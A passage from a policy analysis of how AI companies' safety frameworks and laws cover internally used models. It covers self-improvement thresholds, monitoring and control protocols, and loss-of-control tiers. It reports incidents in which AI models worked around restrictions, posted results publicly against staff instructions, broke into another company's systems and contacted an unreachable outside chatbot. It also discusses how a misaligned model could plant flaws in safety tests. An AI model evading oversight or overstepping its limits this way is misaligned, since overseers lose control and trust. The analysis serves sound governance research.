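13 weeks ÷ 4 weeks ≈ 3 generations

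At the 2024 pace, the same progress would have taken 65 weeks. A company that moved four times as fast as in 2024, finishing a generation every five weeks, could keep up that pace indefinitely without meeting the lagging indicator.

In May 2026, critics objected that this threshold takes effect too late, that OpenAI certifies it itself, and that nobody can measure it. The arithmetic supports the first objection. By the time OpenAI confirmed that research had accelerated fivefold, the model that started the acceleration would be two or three generations old, and the halt would apply to a successor which that model had helped build.

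The leading indicator is meant to detect the danger earlier, but OpenAI specifies no test for a superhuman research scientist. It also does not define the size of a generation, beyond an example involving two of its own products. Someone also has to show that the model, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused the speed-up, a difficulty that Anthropic's twofold threshold shares. These problems are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rule that it tracks a capability only if evaluations can closely track its potential for severe harm.

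The critics are right that the procedure is self-certification, because the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive make the determination and no outside body has to confirm it.

OpenAI's August statements on Astra did not address these objections. The company's best defense is that it doesn't have to wait for proof that a model has reached the Critical threshold. Section 4.4 applies to models forecast to reach Critical, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. This approach works reasonably well in cybersecurity, where evaluators can test a model against defended systems and see how far it gets. It is harder to apply to self-improvement because it is hard to say what result would show that a model is below the threshold.

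### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity. Critics said the company lacked the misalignment safeguards its framework requires for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI answered that those safeguards apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. This ability must include tricking people into helping (social engineering) where the plan needs it.

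OpenAI and its critics could both point to the same row of the framework's main table. The column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without conditions. The neighboring column describes how models able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI applies that condition to the safeguards too. The critics' reading of the commitment is plainer, though OpenAI's is a defensible account of the safeguards' purpose.

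The two readings may differ less than they seem to. Under an appendix to the framework, OpenAI can meet the misalignment standard with one or more of five arguments, including that the model is incapable of acting autonomously. So even on the critics' reading, a model without long-range autonomy could pass. OpenAI would still have to make that argument in a Safeguards Report, with test results, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to accept it, whereas on OpenAI's reading no such report is required.

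Another weakness is that the safeguard depends on a finding of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI cannot yet measure well. OpenAI lists this capability as a Research Category, a label for capabilities that need more study or that matter mainly because they could undermine other safeguards, and says the threat model for it is not yet mature. The safeguard could therefore remain inactive for a long time while agents become steadily more independent. OpenAI also does not define "large-scale."

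### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the frontier AI framework that California requires and as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. When it announced the document on May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

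The legal document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It counts a risk as systemic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. But it applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend on training compute.

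The risk assessment applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to internal models only "in some cases," and only for risks from circumventing oversight. An internal agent that evades its monitors could therefore be covered. That clause would not cover an employee who used an unfiltered internal model to plan a biological attack, because the danger would come from the person and no oversight mechanism would have failed.

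OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can finish complex tasks but deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A model in the middle tier works roughly as well as a human expert and can reliably escape detection by various tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model in the highest tier outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably establish whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

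If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development and internal use (where applicable)". It then records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that conclusion. This record is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It would be valuable for internal research agents if OpenAI applied it to them consistently, but the phrase "in some cases" leaves open whether it will.

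### Astra and the training pause

OpenAI's first publicly described pause of an internal model in 2026 was a response to the model's behavior and had little to do with the company's thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model repeatedly worked around restrictions, and once it posted results on a public site after staff had told it to report only internally. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed this behavior. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

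The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require any of this. Its thresholds measure what a model can do. Misconduct in internal use matters under the framework mainly as evidence that existing safeguards are inadequate or that a High-capability model tends to undermine them.

On August 7, after several days of tests on its then-upcoming model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the framework's Critical threshold. It tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's agentic uses, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

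OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this part of training, a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra would also stay paused until they met the new requirements.

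Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, in which its models had broken into another company's systems in July. In its written statement, however, OpenAI cited both that incident and the findings on Astra as sources of urgency.

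It is debatable whether the pause met the framework's requirement to halt. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new controls but continued some other Astra training and evaluation, so it did not halt all development. In the company's favor, on August 7 it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. That word makes the commitment weaker than it looks, because a developer can satisfy it by writing a standard and also decides whether the standard is good enough.

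On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The post included a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but it rated Astra under the existing version. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

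### Wider monitoring and safety cases

Before August, OpenAI's monitoring focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. It did not cover every training run or other job in which a model used tools. The August rules extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to every use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors run continuously and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that cost more to run. If a serious alert reaches staff and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

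OpenAI estimates that this monitoring requires about 20% as much inference compute, the computing used to run models rather than update their weights, as the activity it monitors. The figure varies widely between workloads and is not a share of OpenAI's total compute. This is still a substantial amount, and a company under competitive pressure could be tempted to reduce it, since the Preparedness Framework does not set a level of monitoring.

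OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further and says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

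A review at this point would happen before a model finishes training, and so before any review triggered by deployment. It would also cover models that OpenAI never intends to release. But "should be required" is a recommendation, and OpenAI wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that on September 20 an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The monitoring worked, but the human decision to stop the job was slow. OpenAI then paused work again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

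### The three-stage policy of November

On November 18, OpenAI brought these practices together in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review. The table summarizes the stages as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections | What comes before the stage |
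|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and other work in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | No earlier stage to review |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work outside isolation | Alignment, automated filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily others can monitor the model |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, automated filters and later investigation of misuse | Broader safety tests, a published system card for frontier models, and outside testing for the most capable |

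OpenAI describes internal deployment as a large change in risk. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so the company has to rely more on the model's good behavior. Some of OpenAI's tests look for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, while others replay records of real coding work to see how the new model would act. The company also applies its public filters against cyber and biological misuse to internal use, which addresses the gap in the biological row of the 2025 framework.

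If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release. The Safety Advisory Group can check decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The review requirement is stronger for internal models than anything in the Preparedness Framework, because it applies before employees use a model for ordinary work, whether or not the model reaches the High capability threshold in any category.

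However, the boundary between the stages depends on where a model runs, and a great deal of work can happen on the research side. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that it assembled to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and it counts this as research. Agents in an isolated environment could do AI research at a similar scale without reaching what OpenAI calls internal deployment, or the tests that precede it. They would still be monitored, and the company can halt research jobs centrally within 35 seconds of an instruction. But isolation does not prevent a misaligned model from leaving a flaw in training data or in a safety test, and staff would take the flaw out of the isolated environment with the results.

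Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework seems to remain in force alongside stricter practices that it doesn't contain. OpenAI promised on August 18 to "evolve" the framework and was still writing rules for training on September 28. The November document is not a new version of the framework, and OpenAI's newsroom page, *Safety*, lists no new framework among the posts from October 7 to November 9. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework before OpenAI adopts them, but the company has not publicly said that the same procedure applies to its newer practices.

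### The example model under OpenAI's rules

The example model would probably be in scope if its developer had adopted the Preparedness Framework. The framework's scope does not depend on training compute, revenue or location, and thousands of agents doing AI research are "significant agents deployed only internally" on any natural reading. The developer could still argue that the model is not a substantial advance over earlier ones and that an existing Safeguards Report covers its risks.

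The planned deployment would trigger the review, so the developer would test the model before the ten weeks began. A model that was High only in self-improvement would need security controls before it could start work. If the model was also High in cybersecurity, as a current frontier model probably would be, the developer would also need safeguards against misalignment. The developer could avoid this second requirement by following OpenAI's reading and finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but that finding would be hard to justify for agents that run by themselves for weeks.

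A Critical rating would stop development until the developer had specified suitable safeguards. The lagging indicator for self-improvement could hardly produce that rating in time, because ten weeks is shorter than the "several months" it requires. At the fivefold pace, however, ten weeks is long enough for two and a half generations of progress. Only the leading indicator, a forecast, or a Critical rating in another category could stop the model while it was in use.

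Under the November policy, the model would have to pass alignment tests before its agents worked with live company systems. If the agents stayed in isolated research environments, the developer would rely on containment and monitoring instead.

The Frontier Governance Framework would add little. At 8 × 10^25 operations, the model is below California's threshold, so it would have to qualify under the EU's lower one. Even then, the assessment would cover it only "in some cases".

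The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive would see the results. The board's committee could ask for them, and employees could request a summary. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of November 16 names METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations as assessors. They might see some of the evidence, depending on what they had agreed to examine. OpenAI's promise to publish covers "major deployments", and its system cards accompany releases, so the public would probably hear of the model only if something went wrong or the company chose to announce it.

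## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Most of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published originated with commitments made at a summit in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had agreed to these voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

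The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The text does not mention internal use, but it is hard to read "lifecycle" as excluding it, and the companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights. Because the commitments do not define "deploying", it is unclear when companies must assess internal use. If the word covers use inside the company, the assessment has to come before that use begins. If it covers only release, the companies still have to assess internal use, but at no specified time.

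One clause covers internal models on either reading. In it, the companies promise not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company sets those thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether a model has crossed them.

The commitments also leave open what outsiders should learn about an unfinished model. Companies should publish how they implement the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They should still share withheld details with trusted actors, again "as appropriate". In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) reads the clauses on assessment and transparency together and addresses the question in the paper's title, which the companies left unanswered.

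The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, asks developers of advanced AI to identify and reduce risks throughout development, including before and during deployment and placement on the market. The code lists deployment and market placement separately, so deployment could include internal use, but no clause states this or sets a threshold that would trigger a review.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, and twelve developers had published frameworks by December 2025. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung, were not on METR's list. Only five of the twelve frameworks covered AI research automation as a separate risk, and Microsoft's included it under a broader heading. The protection the Seoul commitments offer against the risks of internal use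 therefore depends on how each company wrote its framework.

### Google DeepMind's approval for high-risk internal use

Google DeepMind has gone further than most developers in covering internal use in its rules. It already reviewed safety cases before external launches of models that had reached its thresholds. In September 2025, it announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it would extend these reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models with advanced AI research abilities. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on April 17, 2026, and still listed it as the latest version in July.

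The announcement referred to the scale of deployment, but version 3.1 classifies internal deployments by the model's intended use. A "high-risk internal deployment" makes a model available to Google employees for work that could enable a severe threat. The company's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. Intended use is the better test because a few agents that control security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarize documents.

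Three thresholds matter for such a model. The two higher ones are Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's term for abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The lowest is a Tracked Capability Level, a category that version 3.1 introduced for significant but not severe harm.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What must come before high-risk internal use | Recommended security |
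|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | Approval of the remaining risk, with periodic reassessment | Whatever the company judges adequate |
| Research acceleration | Google has used it to speed up AI development, and progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates | Approval, supported by a safety case | RAND level 3 |
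| Research automation | It can fully automate the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Approval, supported by a safety case | RAND level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

To get approval, staff first develop safeguards, such as limiting what the model can do, monitoring it and training it to behave as intended. They test whether a user or the model itself could get around these safeguards in both internal and external use. Then they estimate the remaining risk, taking into account the scale of the deployment, the model's tendencies and any similar incidents. For a model at either research threshold, they add a safety case. The deployment can proceed only once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

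On paper, this is a stronger check than the one in Anthropic's policy, which requires no review before internal use begins. But it has two weaknesses, both in how Google DeepMind would find out that a model had reached a threshold.

Google DeepMind promises a full test against its thresholds, called a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. At other times it assesses risks "as appropriate". It usually runs lighter checks on new versions after each round of post-training to see whether they have improved enough to need another full assessment. These checks could well catch a strong internal model, but the framework does not require a full assessment of a model the company never means to release. Without one, staff may never establish that the model needs approval.

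The other weakness is that the acceleration threshold describes a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development. Researchers must therefore use the model, and the results must show in the pace of progress, before the company has to produce a safety case for that use. OpenAI's lagging indicator has the same flaw. Google DeepMind also gives no figure for "substantially", whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling and OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up.

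Google DeepMind can act before a model reaches a critical level, because it sets an alert threshold slightly below each one. Crossing that threshold triggers a closer look and a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level, it may consist of moving the alert threshold. The company can judge its models by its own research progress as well as by tests. That is sensible, because it sees that progress directly and does not expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

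The automation threshold describes what a model can do, so staff could test for it in advance. The threshold is very high if "any team" means every team, but much lower if automating a single team is enough. In practice, the stealth threshold may apply more often, because less capable models can reach it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the research were being automated while people remained involved. If the report is right, the company is still below the acceleration threshold, and high-risk internal use of Argon would not need a safety case on that ground.

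Google DeepMind requires no approval for several kinds of internal activity. It exempts "further development" of a model, even at the research thresholds, although development and use overlap in a research model. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it requires safeguards against misuse only in external deployments. The company considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders, so an employee with an unfiltered model faces no additional controls.

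The security levels in the table are also flexible. They are recommendations, and Google DeepMind can accept less if its protection matches what other developers apply to similar models. It argues that level 4 would do little good unless every frontier developer adopted it. The argument has some merit, since a thief could target the least protected company, but it also lets each developer wait for the others.

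Google DeepMind does not say who sits in the governance function that approves a deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes the new thresholds but calls the governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. That condition no longer applies once the company has judged an internal model's risk acceptable, and the company has not promised to publish anything about the model.

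### Meta's internal-use reports

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in April 2026, lists internal deployment as one of five kinds of deployment that staff plan for. The earlier framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has added loss of control, which it considers about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind.

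One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios closely fits an internal research model. In it, AI development accelerates until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta's example of an ability that could cause this is autonomously and consistently completing tasks typical of an AI researcher's work. A model could do that long before it could replace an entire research staff, so Meta's scenario covers an earlier stage than Anthropic's threshold. It also compares the pace of research with the company's capacity to test, which arguably measures the danger more directly than a comparison with past years.

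Meta's Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk rate each model's risk before safeguards are applied. A model is "high" risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta must then reduce the risk before deployment. A model is "critical" risk if continued development alone could contribute to such a scenario, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta may continue developing a critical-risk model only if the risks are within acceptable levels.

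In the previous version, which AGORA archives as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" of a critical model whose risk it could not mitigate. The new heading for that row is "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference may be small, even though the new wording sounds weaker, because Meta still bars further development until it has put safeguards in place and validated them. The critical rating, which used to depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, now also applies if continued development could substantially contribute to one.

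Meta's most concrete trigger is in cybersecurity. Staff give a model simple hacking challenges, each with one target and minimal defenses, and allow ten attempts. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and holds back the planned deployment until staff have run harder, more realistic tests. Meta also applies the procedure to internal deployments, using the base model. Read literally, the procedure would keep a strong model from starting internal work until the harder tests were finished. Current frontier models would almost certainly exceed 75%, so the rule could delay a model meant for internal research even if nobody had tested its research ability.

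Meta's rules on biological risk are weaker for internal use. Meta promises not to release a high-risk model externally without strong evidence that its safeguards work, but makes no such promise about using one internally. Only a critical rating takes into account internal use, theft of the weights and the model's own autonomy.

Meta publishes a preparedness report with each closed or open release. The report must include evidence from earlier internal use, but a model that Meta never releases does not get one. For internal models, Meta says it will separately and "regularly" assess the catastrophic risk from their use and give the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate". It also promises faster updates if dangerous capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. Governments could learn from these internal-use reports what release reports would miss, but Meta has not named the authorities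 or specified an interval.

### SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers

METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks gives indirect evidence of how far the others cover internal models, because it records which companies set conditions for halting development and which set them only for halting deployment. A halt on development can stop a model that never leaves the company, but a halt on deployment can do so only if the company counts internal use as deployment.

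In December 2025, Microsoft had conditions for halting both deployment and development. It tracked AI research as part of "advanced autonomy", rated each tracked capability as low, medium, high or critical, and used these ratings in decisions about safeguards and deployment. Amazon had a threshold for automated AI research. If tests showed that a model had crossed it, the development team would apply "appropriate safeguards", but METR found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework.

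NVIDIA did have such a condition, but it had no capability thresholds. Its framework sorted models by their capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, and the dangers it listed were cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and large-scale unlawful discrimination. Autonomous research agents might get a high rating because they act alone. However, the list did not include automated AI research, so the company would have no defined point at which to treat it as a concern.

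The Risk Management Framework of xAI, now part of SpaceX, dates from August 20, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The framework covered malicious use and loss of control and relied heavily on numerical benchmarks, but xAI described these as measures it "may utilize". METR found no condition in it for halting development and no set timing for evaluations. By April 2026 the company was using a document with a different title, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests under this framework for weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but not for AI research automation.

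The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, listed no framework for it or for two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI had published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones and calls for suspending development, deployment or both when a model is in the red zone, which could stop an internal model. But the laboratory wrote the framework as guidance for developers in general, so it is weaker evidence of what any one company has promised.

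The table compares the frameworks. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are based on METR's comparison and are as of December 2025.

| Developer | Version date | Is internal use in scope? | Most relevant trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | April 17, 2026 | Yes, if high-risk | Stealth or AI research thresholds | Approval before use, with a safety case at the research thresholds |
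| Meta | April 2026 | Yes, by name | High or critical risk rating | Safeguards before deployment; for critical models, before further development too |
| SpaceX (xAI) | August 20, 2025; new title by April 2026 | Unclear | Benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control | Possible halt to deployment |
| Microsoft | In force December 2025 | By implication | Rating for advanced autonomy | Safeguards; possible halt to development |
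| Amazon | In force December 2025 | Unclear | Automated AI research threshold | "Appropriate safeguards"; possible halt to deployment |
| NVIDIA | In force December 2025 | By implication | Risk category, with no capability threshold | Possible halt to development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 (first version) | By implication | Red zone | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

### A survey of practice and a scoring of the texts

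A company's practice may differ from its written framework. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about internal deployment in its November 2025 survey, using multiple-choice questions with room for comments. OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear as respondents, though not every company answered every question.

The companies that answered ranged from one with no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment to one that said it made the same effort for internal and external use. OpenAI cited its Critical threshold and wrote that none of its models had reached it, but Astra has since made that answer out of date.

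The institute also asked whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal use. One company had completed them before, and another only afterward. A third had completed the tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness before broad internal use, but not all of the other tests.

Two companies reported that they limited "helpful-only" models to staff with a legitimate research need. One of them also logged all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and the other applied filters against misuse. No company reported live monitoring or checking all internal interactions for abnormal activity, although the survey listed both as options. The survey is small, and the institute relied on the companies' own accounts. But a company has little reason to falsely report that it has no formal requirements, so that answer is probably the most reliable.

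Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the texts instead. In December 2025 they scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That required a separate judgment for each company on each criterion:

12 × 65 = 780

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. This is their most useful result, because it separates practices that no company has developed from those that most companies have not adopted. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the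 twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The scores do not measure coverage of internal use, and Stelling and colleagues credited companies for written commitments regardless of their quality or whether the companies kept them. Low scores are also unsurprising because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. But two of their criticisms apply directly to internal models. They found safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and they objected to phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitment. Google DeepMind uses that phrase when describing the timing of its assessments, and Meta uses it when describing its reports to authorities.

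The METR comparison and the scores both cover several framework versions that have since been replaced. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have issued new versions in 2026, and xAI has changed at least the title of its framework. OpenAI has kept the text of its framework but added stricter practices around it. Where the revisions at Google DeepMind and Meta affect internal use, they mostly extend coverage. Meta made the larger change, since its old framework did not include loss of control.

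### The example model under these frameworks

A developer that had signed only the Seoul commitments would be committed to assessing the example model's risks at some point in the model's life. It could argue that the assessment need not come before the ten weeks of internal use, because "deploy" means release and it never planned to release the model.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, the model would be in scope despite its training compute, because the company defines frontier models by comparison with its other models. Thousands of agents automating AI research closely match the framework's example of high-risk internal deployment. If staff had already found that the model could evade basic oversight, the agents could not start without approval. If it could also automate the work of research teams, the developer would need a safety case. But the framework sets a fixed point for the full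 assessment only before external release. If nobody had run that assessment, the agents could start without approval or a safety case. The acceleration threshold would probably apply too late, since ten weeks may not be long enough to show that progress has sped up.

Under Meta's framework, the cybersecurity tests would probably be the first thing to delay the agents. The developer would also have to consider whether the model was speeding up research so much that the developer could not evaluate the results. A high risk rating would require safeguards before the agents started work, and a critical rating could stop development.

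Amazon would apply safeguards if tests showed that the model had crossed the company's research threshold, and Microsoft's autonomy rating could support a halt. At NVIDIA or xAI, the model would have to raise concern for some other reason, such as its hacking ability or signs that staff were losing control of it.

Google DeepMind would send the result to an unnamed governance body, and would share it with a government only if a serious risk remained unmitigated. Meta would show it to two named executives and might give the authorities a summary. Neither company would have to tell the public that the model had existed.

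## Which models and developers the laws count: compute, revenue and public offering

A company can choose which models its safety framework covers, but a law has to define them. Most lawmakers base this definition on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California also considers the developer's revenue. China instead bases coverage on whether a company offers its model to the public.

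A compute test does not depend on release, so it can cover a model that its developer keeps internal. It can also miss a very capable model. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year fell below the American compute threshold.

### Estimating training compute

In a dense model, every parameter (an adjustable weight) helps process every token (a word or part of a word). Engineers estimate the training compute of such a model with a rule of thumb:

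training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula uses only the active parameters.

The example model's total is 8 × 10^25 operations. Suppose it is dense, with 400 billion parameters, and its developer first trained it on 25 trillion tokens of text:

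6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

Reinforcement learning comes on top. The model writes attempts at a task, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, at about six more. With 6.25 trillion tokens of attempts, that adds:

8 × (4 × 10^11) × (6.25 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^25

The two stages total 8 × 10^25. The first formula also applies to fine-tuning on prepared examples, which usually adds little because the datasets are small.

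Here the later stage is a quarter of total training compute. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage accounted for 90–99%, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, so how a law treated the later stage mattered much less.

A developer can calculate its total from its own records, but outsiders have to guess both the parameters and the tokens. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, revised an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models after the company's disclosure. The old guess was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, and the new one is about 450 billion and 60:

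6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^26

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25

The first figure is three times the American threshold, and the second is below it. An informed outsider could not tell whether these models exceeded the threshold until the company gave a hint.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The California Department of Technology reproduces the definitions on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

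Under this cumulative rule, if a company fine-tunes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into an unfiltered version for its own staff, the original operations count toward the new version's total. The new version is therefore a frontier model too, however little compute the fine-tuning used. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, is less clear. The definition does not mention the larger model's compute, so a developer could argue that it does not count toward the smaller model's total.

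Compute used to run a model doesn't count as training compute, so thousands of agents working for ten weeks add nothing to the example model's count unless the developer trains the model further. If the developer did so, at 3 × 10^24 operations a week, the model would pass 10^26 operations in the seventh week of use. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use enough compute, but on a literal reading the model is not a frontier model until the run has passed 10^26. Staff could be using an early checkpoint before then.

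The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue "in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the preceding calendar year. Legislators first set this threshold at $100 million to spare startups, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. Revenue is an awkward test for internal use because it measures what a company sells. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products could use a frontier model for its own research and still not count as large.

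A company must meet both tests to be a large frontier developer, and the compute test applies to each model. The example company's $20 billion is forty times the revenue threshold, but it is not a frontier developer unless it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it has, it is a large frontier developer and must send the state summaries of risk from internal use. These summaries concern "its frontier models", according to the digest that opens LegiScan's *Bill Text*, so they would still leave out the example model.

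New York's RAISE Act now uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The version the legislature first passed also covered distilled models above a certain cost, but the 2026 amendments aligned its definitions with California's. Illinois has since enacted a law that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as inspired by SB 53.

### The European Union and South Korea

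The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The example model used eight times that amount.

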